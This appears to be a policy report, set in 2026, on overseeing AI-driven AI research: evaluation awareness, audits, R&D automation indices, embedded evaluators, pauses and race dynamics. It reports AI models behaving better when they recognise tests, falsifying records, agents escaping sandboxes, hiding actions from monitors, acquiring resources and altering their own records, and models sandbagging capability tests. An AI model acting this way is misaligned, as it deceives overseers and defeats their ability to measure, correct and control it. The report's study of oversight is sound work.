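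Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability directly in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models to tell records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, the scores may overstate what they do unprompted. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

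A model that gets better at recognising tests could look safer even if its behaviour in real use stayed the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 4%. If a later version recognises 80%, they will measure 1%, and the company may think it has removed three quarters of the problem.

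Recognising a test doesn't always lead to good behaviour, however. In many of OpenAI's tests, o3 misbehaved at least as often as before, while it reasoned more about grading and monitoring. A model may also behave worse in a test because it assumes its actions have no real consequences, and it could assume the same in a real situation. AISI doesn't yet know how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

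Reading a model's reasoning helps only as long as the model writes down what it has noticed. In one test that tempted o3 to falsify records, reasoning about grading and monitoring fell from 54.9% of cases in late capability training to 2.7% in the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing that reasoning down. Some researchers have altered the internal activity linked to recognising tests, which changed the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results, so readers can judge how much to trust the results.

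### How much a clean report should reassure

A clean red-team report shows that particular people and tools, with a certain amount of time and access, found no serious failure in one version of a system. How much that should reassure a company depends on how often the same search would have found a failure that was there. If people start with a 10% belief that a model has a hidden flaw, and the search finds such flaws 58% of the time with no false alarms, a clean report lowers the probability to:

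(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

At the 22.2% success rate for AuditBench's hardest models, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden failure only to 8%. Applying the 3/n rule to clean tests doesn't improve on this, because the rule limits only the rate of failures that the tests would detect if they occurred.

Repeating a search with the same method helps less than it would if the searches were independent. Sixteen independent searches, each with a 22.2% chance of finding a flaw, would all miss it less than 2% of the time. But in one group of AuditBench models, ordinary chat revealed a hidden hostility to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, while some other tools revealed it in 15. A company using chat would have learned much more by switching to one of those tools than by running another 16 chats.

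A report would therefore be more useful if it gave the team's success rate on planted flaws in a similar system, its false-alarm rate, and how often the model seemed to recognise the tests. Few companies could produce all this for every version. The experts in Taylor and colleagues' study spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model, and still misjudged three. Auditing 1,000 variants that thoroughly would take 24 people about a year, and a company in a fast improvement loop would have replaced most of the variants by then.

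## What outsiders can see and verify

People outside an AI company usually see its models late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have spent months using the model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next one. An improvement loop could repeat several times before a rule that applies at release had any effect.

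OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. If AI progress were ten times faster, the same delay would allow what is now five years' worth of progress before the public saw anything.

Companies may also choose to keep their best research models to themselves. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 12 of them said that selling such a model would help competitors. Ten mentioned that chips can't serve customers and do research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. But ten participants expected the need for revenue and new investment to push companies towards release. A company could address both concerns by selling a weaker version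 and keeping the stronger one. The public would then see regular releases but still know little about the system doing the research.

Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company that developed it. An outside tester can't learn from the model whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or how quickly staff respond to an alert. Both mattered in the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while the agents involved were still in testing.

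GovAI wants companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 ways to measure these and related quantities, and the weaknesses of each.

### Can Claude measure its own share of the work?

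A company can estimate how much of its research is done by AI by tracking how researchers spend their time, or what share of its computing power goes to its own AI agents. Both measures can change for other reasons, such as new priorities or a fall in customer demand. The number of human researchers is also a poor guide, because people may become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so a company close to full automation might still be hiring.

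Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the work directly, but its ratings come from Claude models that process the company's work records. By those ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August.

The rating model could easily mistake close collaboration for leadership. Suppose Claude really led 15% of tasks, and the rater recognised 90% of those but wrongly gave the same rating to 15% of the others. Then:

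measured share = (0.15 × 0.9) + (0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 26%

The February figure of less than 1% is somewhat reassuring, because a rater with that error rate would have reported about 15% even if Claude had led nothing. If the same model rated both months by the same rules, rater error alone is unlikely to explain the rise unless the records also changed, which they may have. If Claude now writes more of the messages that describe its own work, and makes that work sound more independent than it was, the index would rise even if Claude led no more of the work than before.

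The result also depends on how a company weights its tasks. If Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 74 that take five hours each, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 7% of the hours. Agents may take on minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, which raises their share without replacing any human work.

Outsiders could check much of this with fairly little effort. They could draw 400 tasks at random, read the full records, interview the staff involved and rate each task without seeing Claude's rating. This would give the true share to within about four percentage points. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other companies could reproduce the index with outside validation. A fair comparison between companies would require the same rater to apply the same categories to all of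 them.

Even an accurate index could understate the most important change. If choosing research directions were the only work people still did, and it made up 5% of the total, automating it could remove the main bottleneck but would raise the index by only five points. Chan and colleagues warn that most of their measures also record automation only after it has happened.

### Pace, spending and decisions

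A company can measure the pace of progress by tracking how much less computing power it needs each year to reach the same test score. This measure doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising, or whether the gains came from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Outside testers can run the same tests, but they need access to the company's unreleased models to get a current result.

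In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in pace, according to a summary by the organisation Globaia. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, but got a higher figure than Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. This is stronger evidence of acceleration than the public trends discussed earlier, but it covers only one company, and a benchmark trend can't show by itself how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

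Surveys of staff are a weak substitute for such measurements. Anthropic's researchers typically reported being four times as productive with AI, and the company estimated that doubling its overall pace through such gains would take an effect about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this estimate and guesses that a doubling would only require researchers to work about five times as fast. On that estimate, a true fourfold gain would already put Anthropic close to a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains or Anthropic underestimated their effect, and the survey can't show which.

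For research spending, Chan and colleagues suggest a simple ratio:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending

The capital share should rise as AI replaces human labour, but it can rise for other reasons. A company that spends $100 million on staff and $300 million on computing has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by half, the share becomes 82% even if nobody works differently. GovAI wants companies to report computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers separately, because economists need that split to estimate the returns to research, r. Financial auditors could check most of these figures against invoices and payroll.

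Outsiders would find it harder to check how much computing power goes to safety, since someone has to decide which projects count. Mint reports that in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of people's time without much computing. That week may also have been unrepresentative. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached any conclusions.

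The use of AI in high-stakes decisions may matter most for oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever a company launches a large training run, reallocates its chips or deploys a model. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and a formal approval doesn't prove that anyone examined the recommendation. An auditor could compare the survey with meeting notes and drafts, or ask the person who approved a decision to explain it.

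Companies should also report incidents, but incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how good the monitoring is. Anthropic's online monitor checks every action by agents on its most-used internal platform. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 across a billion decisions. If every block was correct and the monitor catches nine in ten dangerous actions, agents attempted about 24,000 that month. If it catches one in ten, they attempted more than 200,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the catch rate by instructing a model to sabotage research in a realistic test environment. An outsider who ran that test could interpret the incident figures much better.

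### Evaluators inside the company

All these checks require someone who can see the company's private records. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its unreleased systems and records. GovAI compares the idea to how the United States supervises banks and nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations resident inspectors at power plants. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas AI companies currently choose their own evaluators.

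In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

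Accenture's independence is open to question. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, which seems better if they can raise the money.

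Evaluators' power depends mainly on what they can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings without it. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has already worked with have control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

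METR's November assessment suggests that Anthropic's arrangement has value. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the public had an outside estimate that included unreleased models. But Anthropic could still withdraw part of the investigation, as it did with the computing check. An evaluator should at least be able to report every request that a company refused or cancelled.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. thezvi considers them good choices but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't get employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House commitments and didn't mention the pledge.

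Evaluators who rely on interviews will also learn less if staff think they could be fired for speaking candidly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

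Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer, which are easier to judge than a general statement that safety practices are adequate. For example, if a company claims that a monitor checks every agent before it acts, an evaluator could search the company's systems for agents that bypass the monitor, then publish the claim with a verdict. Apollo Research has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do such work itself, but it also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings.

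### Warning signs of losing control

Evaluators also need to know which findings should worry them most. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to track approaching threats. Their report, for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists seven warning signs:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate
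- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources or permissions without authorisation
- competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but was not the intended one
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour, including through changes it makes to itself

Researchers have already observed all seven in some form. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore grade the danger by where the signs appear and how serious they are:

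| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
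| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The scale is harder to apply to internal development than to products. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. But agents coordinated without permission, took resources they had no right to and tried to alter their own records, all on a real company's servers. At least three of the signs appeared in one case, which meets part of the description of level 4. Evaluators using this scale would need a rule for tests that affect the outside world.

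They would also need to agree on what each level should trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's new *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* starts from the observation that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

### What AI researchers want

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and asked the 25 who agreed to take part about this in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The team found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so we can't infer from the proportions what AI researchers in general believe.

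Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed much more about an intelligence explosion. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as a lack of original ideas. Company staff said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies attract believers and have a financial reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be true, and neither helps much in determining how fast AI will progress.

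Participants were also divided over red lines, meaning limits that trigger a strong response from companies or governments when an AI system crosses them. A precise limit, such as a score on one test, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. Participants also worried that governments would set limits too early, blocking useful work, or too late to make a difference. One former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple rule is hard to argue with.

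There was more support for transparency. Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured it, although only five clearly preferred it to red lines. Participants could want both. The paper's figures on secrecy seem inconsistent. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced research models for internal use, but in the main results only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did. One researcher developed the themes alone, and Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts, so small differences in the counts deserve little weight. The interviews took place before the incidents and company disclosures of 2026, which may have changed some participants' views.

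### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires much less transparency than these researchers wanted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (quoted by Chan and colleagues). Developers must also send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. But a company could comply without disclosing what share of its research is led by AI, or how fast that share is growing.

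The EU AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used to train the models it covers, but it excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This exclusion may apply to a model that already does research inside the company, depending on what counts as putting it into service. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). GovAI cites the Californian and New York laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and concludes that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

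The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September goes further in one respect, because signatories pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. But the accord is voluntary, and it does not specify who pays the evaluators, what they can see or whom they report to. A company could choose a friendly evaluator, limit the assessment to one product and still claim to have kept its pledge.

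GovAI would replace this discretion with standard reporting requirements. It also suggests that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a new model internally. Stronger requirements would apply mainly to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or pass some threshold of ability in it. Tests before internal use would cover a stage that release-based rules miss, but they would delay every round of self-improvement.

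### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. How a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy to competitors, and an evaluator who later joins a rival could bring trade secrets with them. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having staff observe would make it harder for employees to speak freely. Information about a model's risks also often overlaps with what the company considers a trade secret, so a rule that protects all trade secrets could hide the most important findings.

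Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect companies' most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The totals would protect individual companies but could hide one that was accelerating much faster than the rest, so someone with the power to act would still need to see each company's figures.

Security is a stronger reason for confidentiality. A report that explained exactly which actions a monitor misses would help attackers, and perhaps future models that read it. Evaluators could instead publish the monitor's overall catch rate and give the details only to the company and the government. The evaluators' computers and accounts would give hackers another way in, so they would need the same security as those of the company's staff. These are good reasons to limit who sees the details, but not to let the company alone decide whether a problem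 exists.

Some indicators are much harder to produce than others. Companies already track their staff numbers, computing and research spending, so reporting them should take little work. A random check of 400 tasks would take 200 hours at half an hour per task. Tracing faults in AI-written work back to the reviews that missed them would take much more work, because companies would have to build new systems to record who or what wrote each part.

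Skilled evaluators may be the scarcest resource. Most of them work for a handful of small nonprofits, and one of these, METR, is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a rule against working at two companies at once applied to whole organisations, it would protect trade secrets but force METR to choose between the two companies. The public would also lose one of the few groups able to compare them from the inside.

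## Slowing or stopping the loop

If an outside evaluator finds that a company's newest model is deceiving its monitors, someone has to slow or stop the work. This is much easier if people have already agreed what to measure, what result should trigger action, who decides, and what evidence would let the work restart. GovAI recommends measures including a speed limit on capability growth, isolated research environments, the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements to pace progress. Governments could also limit the computing power companies use.

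These proposals leave many details open, so the table gives one plausible version of each:

| Instrument | What people measure | What triggers it | Who decides | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | The rise in a test score, or the time since the last generation | The score rises too far, or a new model is ready too soon | A regulator, using outside testers | Enough time passes |
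| Compute limit | The computing power a training run uses | A planned run exceeds the limit | A regulator that licenses large runs | The developer demonstrates stronger safeguards |
| Isolated environment | Whether agents can reach the internet or other systems | A model passes a threshold of hacking ability | The company's security staff, with outside checks | Evidence that a particular task is safe with more access |
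| Authority to halt an experiment | Alerts from monitors | An agent has probably crossed a security boundary | A named person on duty, who needs nobody's permission | Someone outside the experiment accepts an explanation of what happened |
| Coordinated pause | Whether every participant has stopped the same work | An agreed warning sign at any participant | Governments, or companies jointly | All participants meet the agreed safety conditions |

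A fixed limit on computing power would do little to slow a loop driven by software improvements. If software efficiency doubles every four months, a company can get eight times as much from the same computing power after a year. To cancel this out, the regulator would have to halve the limit every four months, or every 12 days if progress became ten times as fast.

Isolation and halts mostly limit the damage that agents can do while the loop runs. OpenAI now designs its research networks so that compromising one service is not enough to give an agent access to the internet. This makes an escape less likely, but even perfectly isolated agents could still design a dangerous successor.

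### Speed limits and how to get around them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. One of his proposals is a speed limit that would require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

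A wait like this slows development much more in a fast loop than it does today. If a company needs 120 days to build each generation, a 14-day wait lowers its pace by about 10%, and a 90-day wait lowers it by 43%. If each generation takes only 12 days, the same waits lower the pace by 54% and 88%. These figures are upper estimates, because the company can keep working with its older model while it waits. It could also put more improvements into each generation, or describe a major upgrade as minor so that it doesn't count as a new model.

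Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that the company itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capability research. Some research fits both categories. For example, a method that makes a model better at following long instructions might make it both safer and a better researcher.

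GovAI's speed limit would apply to capabilities themselves. Let I(t) be the score of a company's best model on day t, on an index that combines many tests. The rule might be:

I(t) − I(t − 90) ≤ 5

Suppose the index currently rises by 15 points a year. That is about 3.7 points in 90 days, so the company complies without changing anything. If progress became ten times as fast, the company would use up its 5 points in 12 days and have to wait another 78 days before it could use anything better.

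But a company could meet this limit without slowing the loop. Suppose the index is the average of ten tests, and only one measures skill at AI research. A model that gains 30 points on that test and none on the others raises the index by 3 points, so it stays within the limit even though it may have become far better at AI research.

The score also describes a single copy of a model. A company could do much more research without changing the score by running ten times as many copies, or by dividing the work among specialised models with modest overall scores. Progress is also hard to measure with tests that models have nearly mastered, because a model that already answers 98% of the questions correctly can hardly raise its score, however much it improves.

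Companies could also manipulate the measurement, such as by submitting a version with weaker tools or less time to think. A model might also deliberately underperform without anyone asking it to. If the true score had risen by 8 points but the tests showed a rise of 5, the company would appear to comply. Under a limit of 5 points per calendar quarter, a company could gain 5 points on 31 March and another 5 on 1 April. The rolling 90-day window prevents this.

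Regulators could cap the research score separately, let outside testers set up the models, and limit the computing power that goes to AI researchers, but each addition would make the rule harder to enforce. A waiting period seems the better place to start because it is easier to check, requiring only a record of dates and a definition of a new model.

Ya Libnan reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed shared limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. This would keep a company from advancing until its safeguards were ready, which a speed limit wouldn't do. But someone would have to judge the proof, which would be at least as difficult as judging a safety case.

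### What the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI has committed to slow or stop development whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and it cites its pause after the Hugging Face attack as an example.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued | Condition for a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and work on customer products | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
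| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence that its safeguards worked and the models were aligned |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Tests in which AI agents tried to escape | Repairs, tighter network limits and better shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, from November | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic's own satisfaction with security and alignment |

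OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer restrictions. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each type of work separately and let some resume under new controls. By 18 August, a significant number of workloads for its Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research and work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the hold on its largest run ended on 28 August.

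The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found ways to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a fairly modest standard, because the agents can make thousands of attempts.

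OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

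Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that over the summer it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Unlike those pauses, the delay that Amodei announced in November was not caused by an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation.

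Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). UA.News also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company expects to recover some of the lost time because smaller-scale research continues. It could therefore start the next training run with better methods and make a larger jump in capability than it would have in November.

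Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could verify the delay, since only Anthropic's own documents give the original and new dates. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle the remaining questions.

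At today's pace, a rival that kept working could make its software only about 27% more efficient in six weeks. These 2026 pauses therefore show that companies will accept a short delay while progress is fairly slow. They are much weaker evidence that a company would pause during a fast loop, when it would have far more to lose.

### Why companies hesitate to stop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors continued. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change, under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.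 The argument for such a condition is that a company that stops while its rivals continue loses influence and leaves the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did in November, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to examine this problem. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, and its rival gains nothing from this. Each party's process also causes expected damage d to both of them. (Conitzer calls this r.) If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

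| | B starts | B doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2d, 1 − 2d | 1 − d, −d |
| A doesn't start | −d, 1 − d | 0, 0 |

If B doesn't start, A gets 1 − d by starting and 0 by holding back. If B starts, A gets 1 − 2d by starting and −d by holding back. Starting improves A's payoff by 1 − d in both cases, so A should start whenever d is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2d, so they are better off than if neither had started only if d is below 1/2. When d is between 1/2 and 1, the parties face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each has a reason to start even though both would be better off if neither did.

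Conitzer then considers damage that doesn't add up. For example, either self-improving AI always ends humanity or it never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger, so both parties get 1 − d if both start. He works through these cases:

| Damage | Both start | Only A starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1/4, adds up | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | 0, 0 | Both start and both gain |
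| d = 3/4, adds up | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | 0, 0 | Both start and both lose |
| d = 3/2, adds up | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | 0, 0 | Neither starts |
| d = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 | 0, 0 | Either both start or neither does |

In the last case, neither party would start if it were alone. But if A expects B to start, A faces the danger either way and might as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares them to two tenants who light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable, each because the other does. He thinks they might reach this point gradually, if small candles had always been safe and only large ones were now available.

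A party's choice in this case depends on how much it trusts its rival. Let p be the probability that B starts. A gets 1 − d if it starts, whatever B does, and −pd on average if it holds back. Starting is therefore better when:

p > 1 − 1/d

With d at 3/2, A should start if it thinks the chance that B will is more than one in three. With d at 10, the chance would have to be above 90%. So the parties can hold back despite a lot of mistrust if they agree that the danger is extreme, but if they consider it moderate, even a small suspicion could lead them to start.

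The game leaves out an important fear, that a party that holds back will fall permanently behind. We can add this as an extra loss, k, for a party that doesn't start when its rival does. In the third row of the table, holding back while the rival starts would then give −3/2 − k instead of −3/2. If k is above 1/2, this is worse than the −2 that each gets if both start, so a party that expects its rival to start will start too, even though a second process doubles the damage. Conitzer concludes that people don't yet understand the risks well enough to say what d is.

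### Checking that everyone has stopped

Companies could escape this situation if each could see that the others had stopped. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Such a pledge would take effect only if all the leading developers stopped the same kinds of work at the same time and could check on each other.

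*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, argues that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow or stop the loop. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask for an immediate pause. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

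Some checks, such as inspecting chips at random, could work well. Suppose a company has a million chips and secretly uses 5% of them to train a model. An inspector who could see what any chip was doing would have a 95% chance of finding part of the hidden run after examining 60 chips at random (1 − 0.95^60). A small sample is enough because a large training run has to use many chips at once.

But the inspector would need a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rented abroad, and a way to tell what each was doing. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, and from outside this can look very similar to serving customers. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a new data centre but not what an existing one was computing.

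Better software also makes a run easier to hide. If efficiency doubles every four months, a run that needs 50,000 chips today will need about 6,250 in a year. The inspector would then have to examine about 480 chips to have the same chance of finding it. A pause of several years would therefore need checks that kept improving. It might also have to cover the smaller experiments that produce better software, which are far harder to detect.

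The United States and China are not yet close to an agreement of this kind. After a summit in September, they agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than the limited steps from that summit.

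Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to China's account, the countries would also cooperate more on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough, and Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting.

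None of this limits AI research or lets either country inspect the other's. An incident channel might still make it easier to begin negotiating a pause, because officials would already be exchanging technical reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If countries can't agree to stop, they might try to deter each other from continuing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rival would expect this, which would give it a reason not to try.

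A country could begin by spying on a rival's AI project and covertly interfering with its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres physically. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists to some extent, because large AI projects are hard to hide and much easier to damage than to protect. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by keeping data centres away from cities. The idea is attractive because it needs little trust. A country also has a selfish reason to carry out the threat, since a rival's superintelligence could endanger it whether or not the rival controlled the system.

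Critics doubt that countries could detect a dangerous project reliably enough. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is making such a bid, and an intelligence agency detects 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If a government attacked every project the agency flagged, slightly more than half of its targets would be harmless. A loop driven by software improvements also needs no new data centre, so the agency might not notice it until it was too late.

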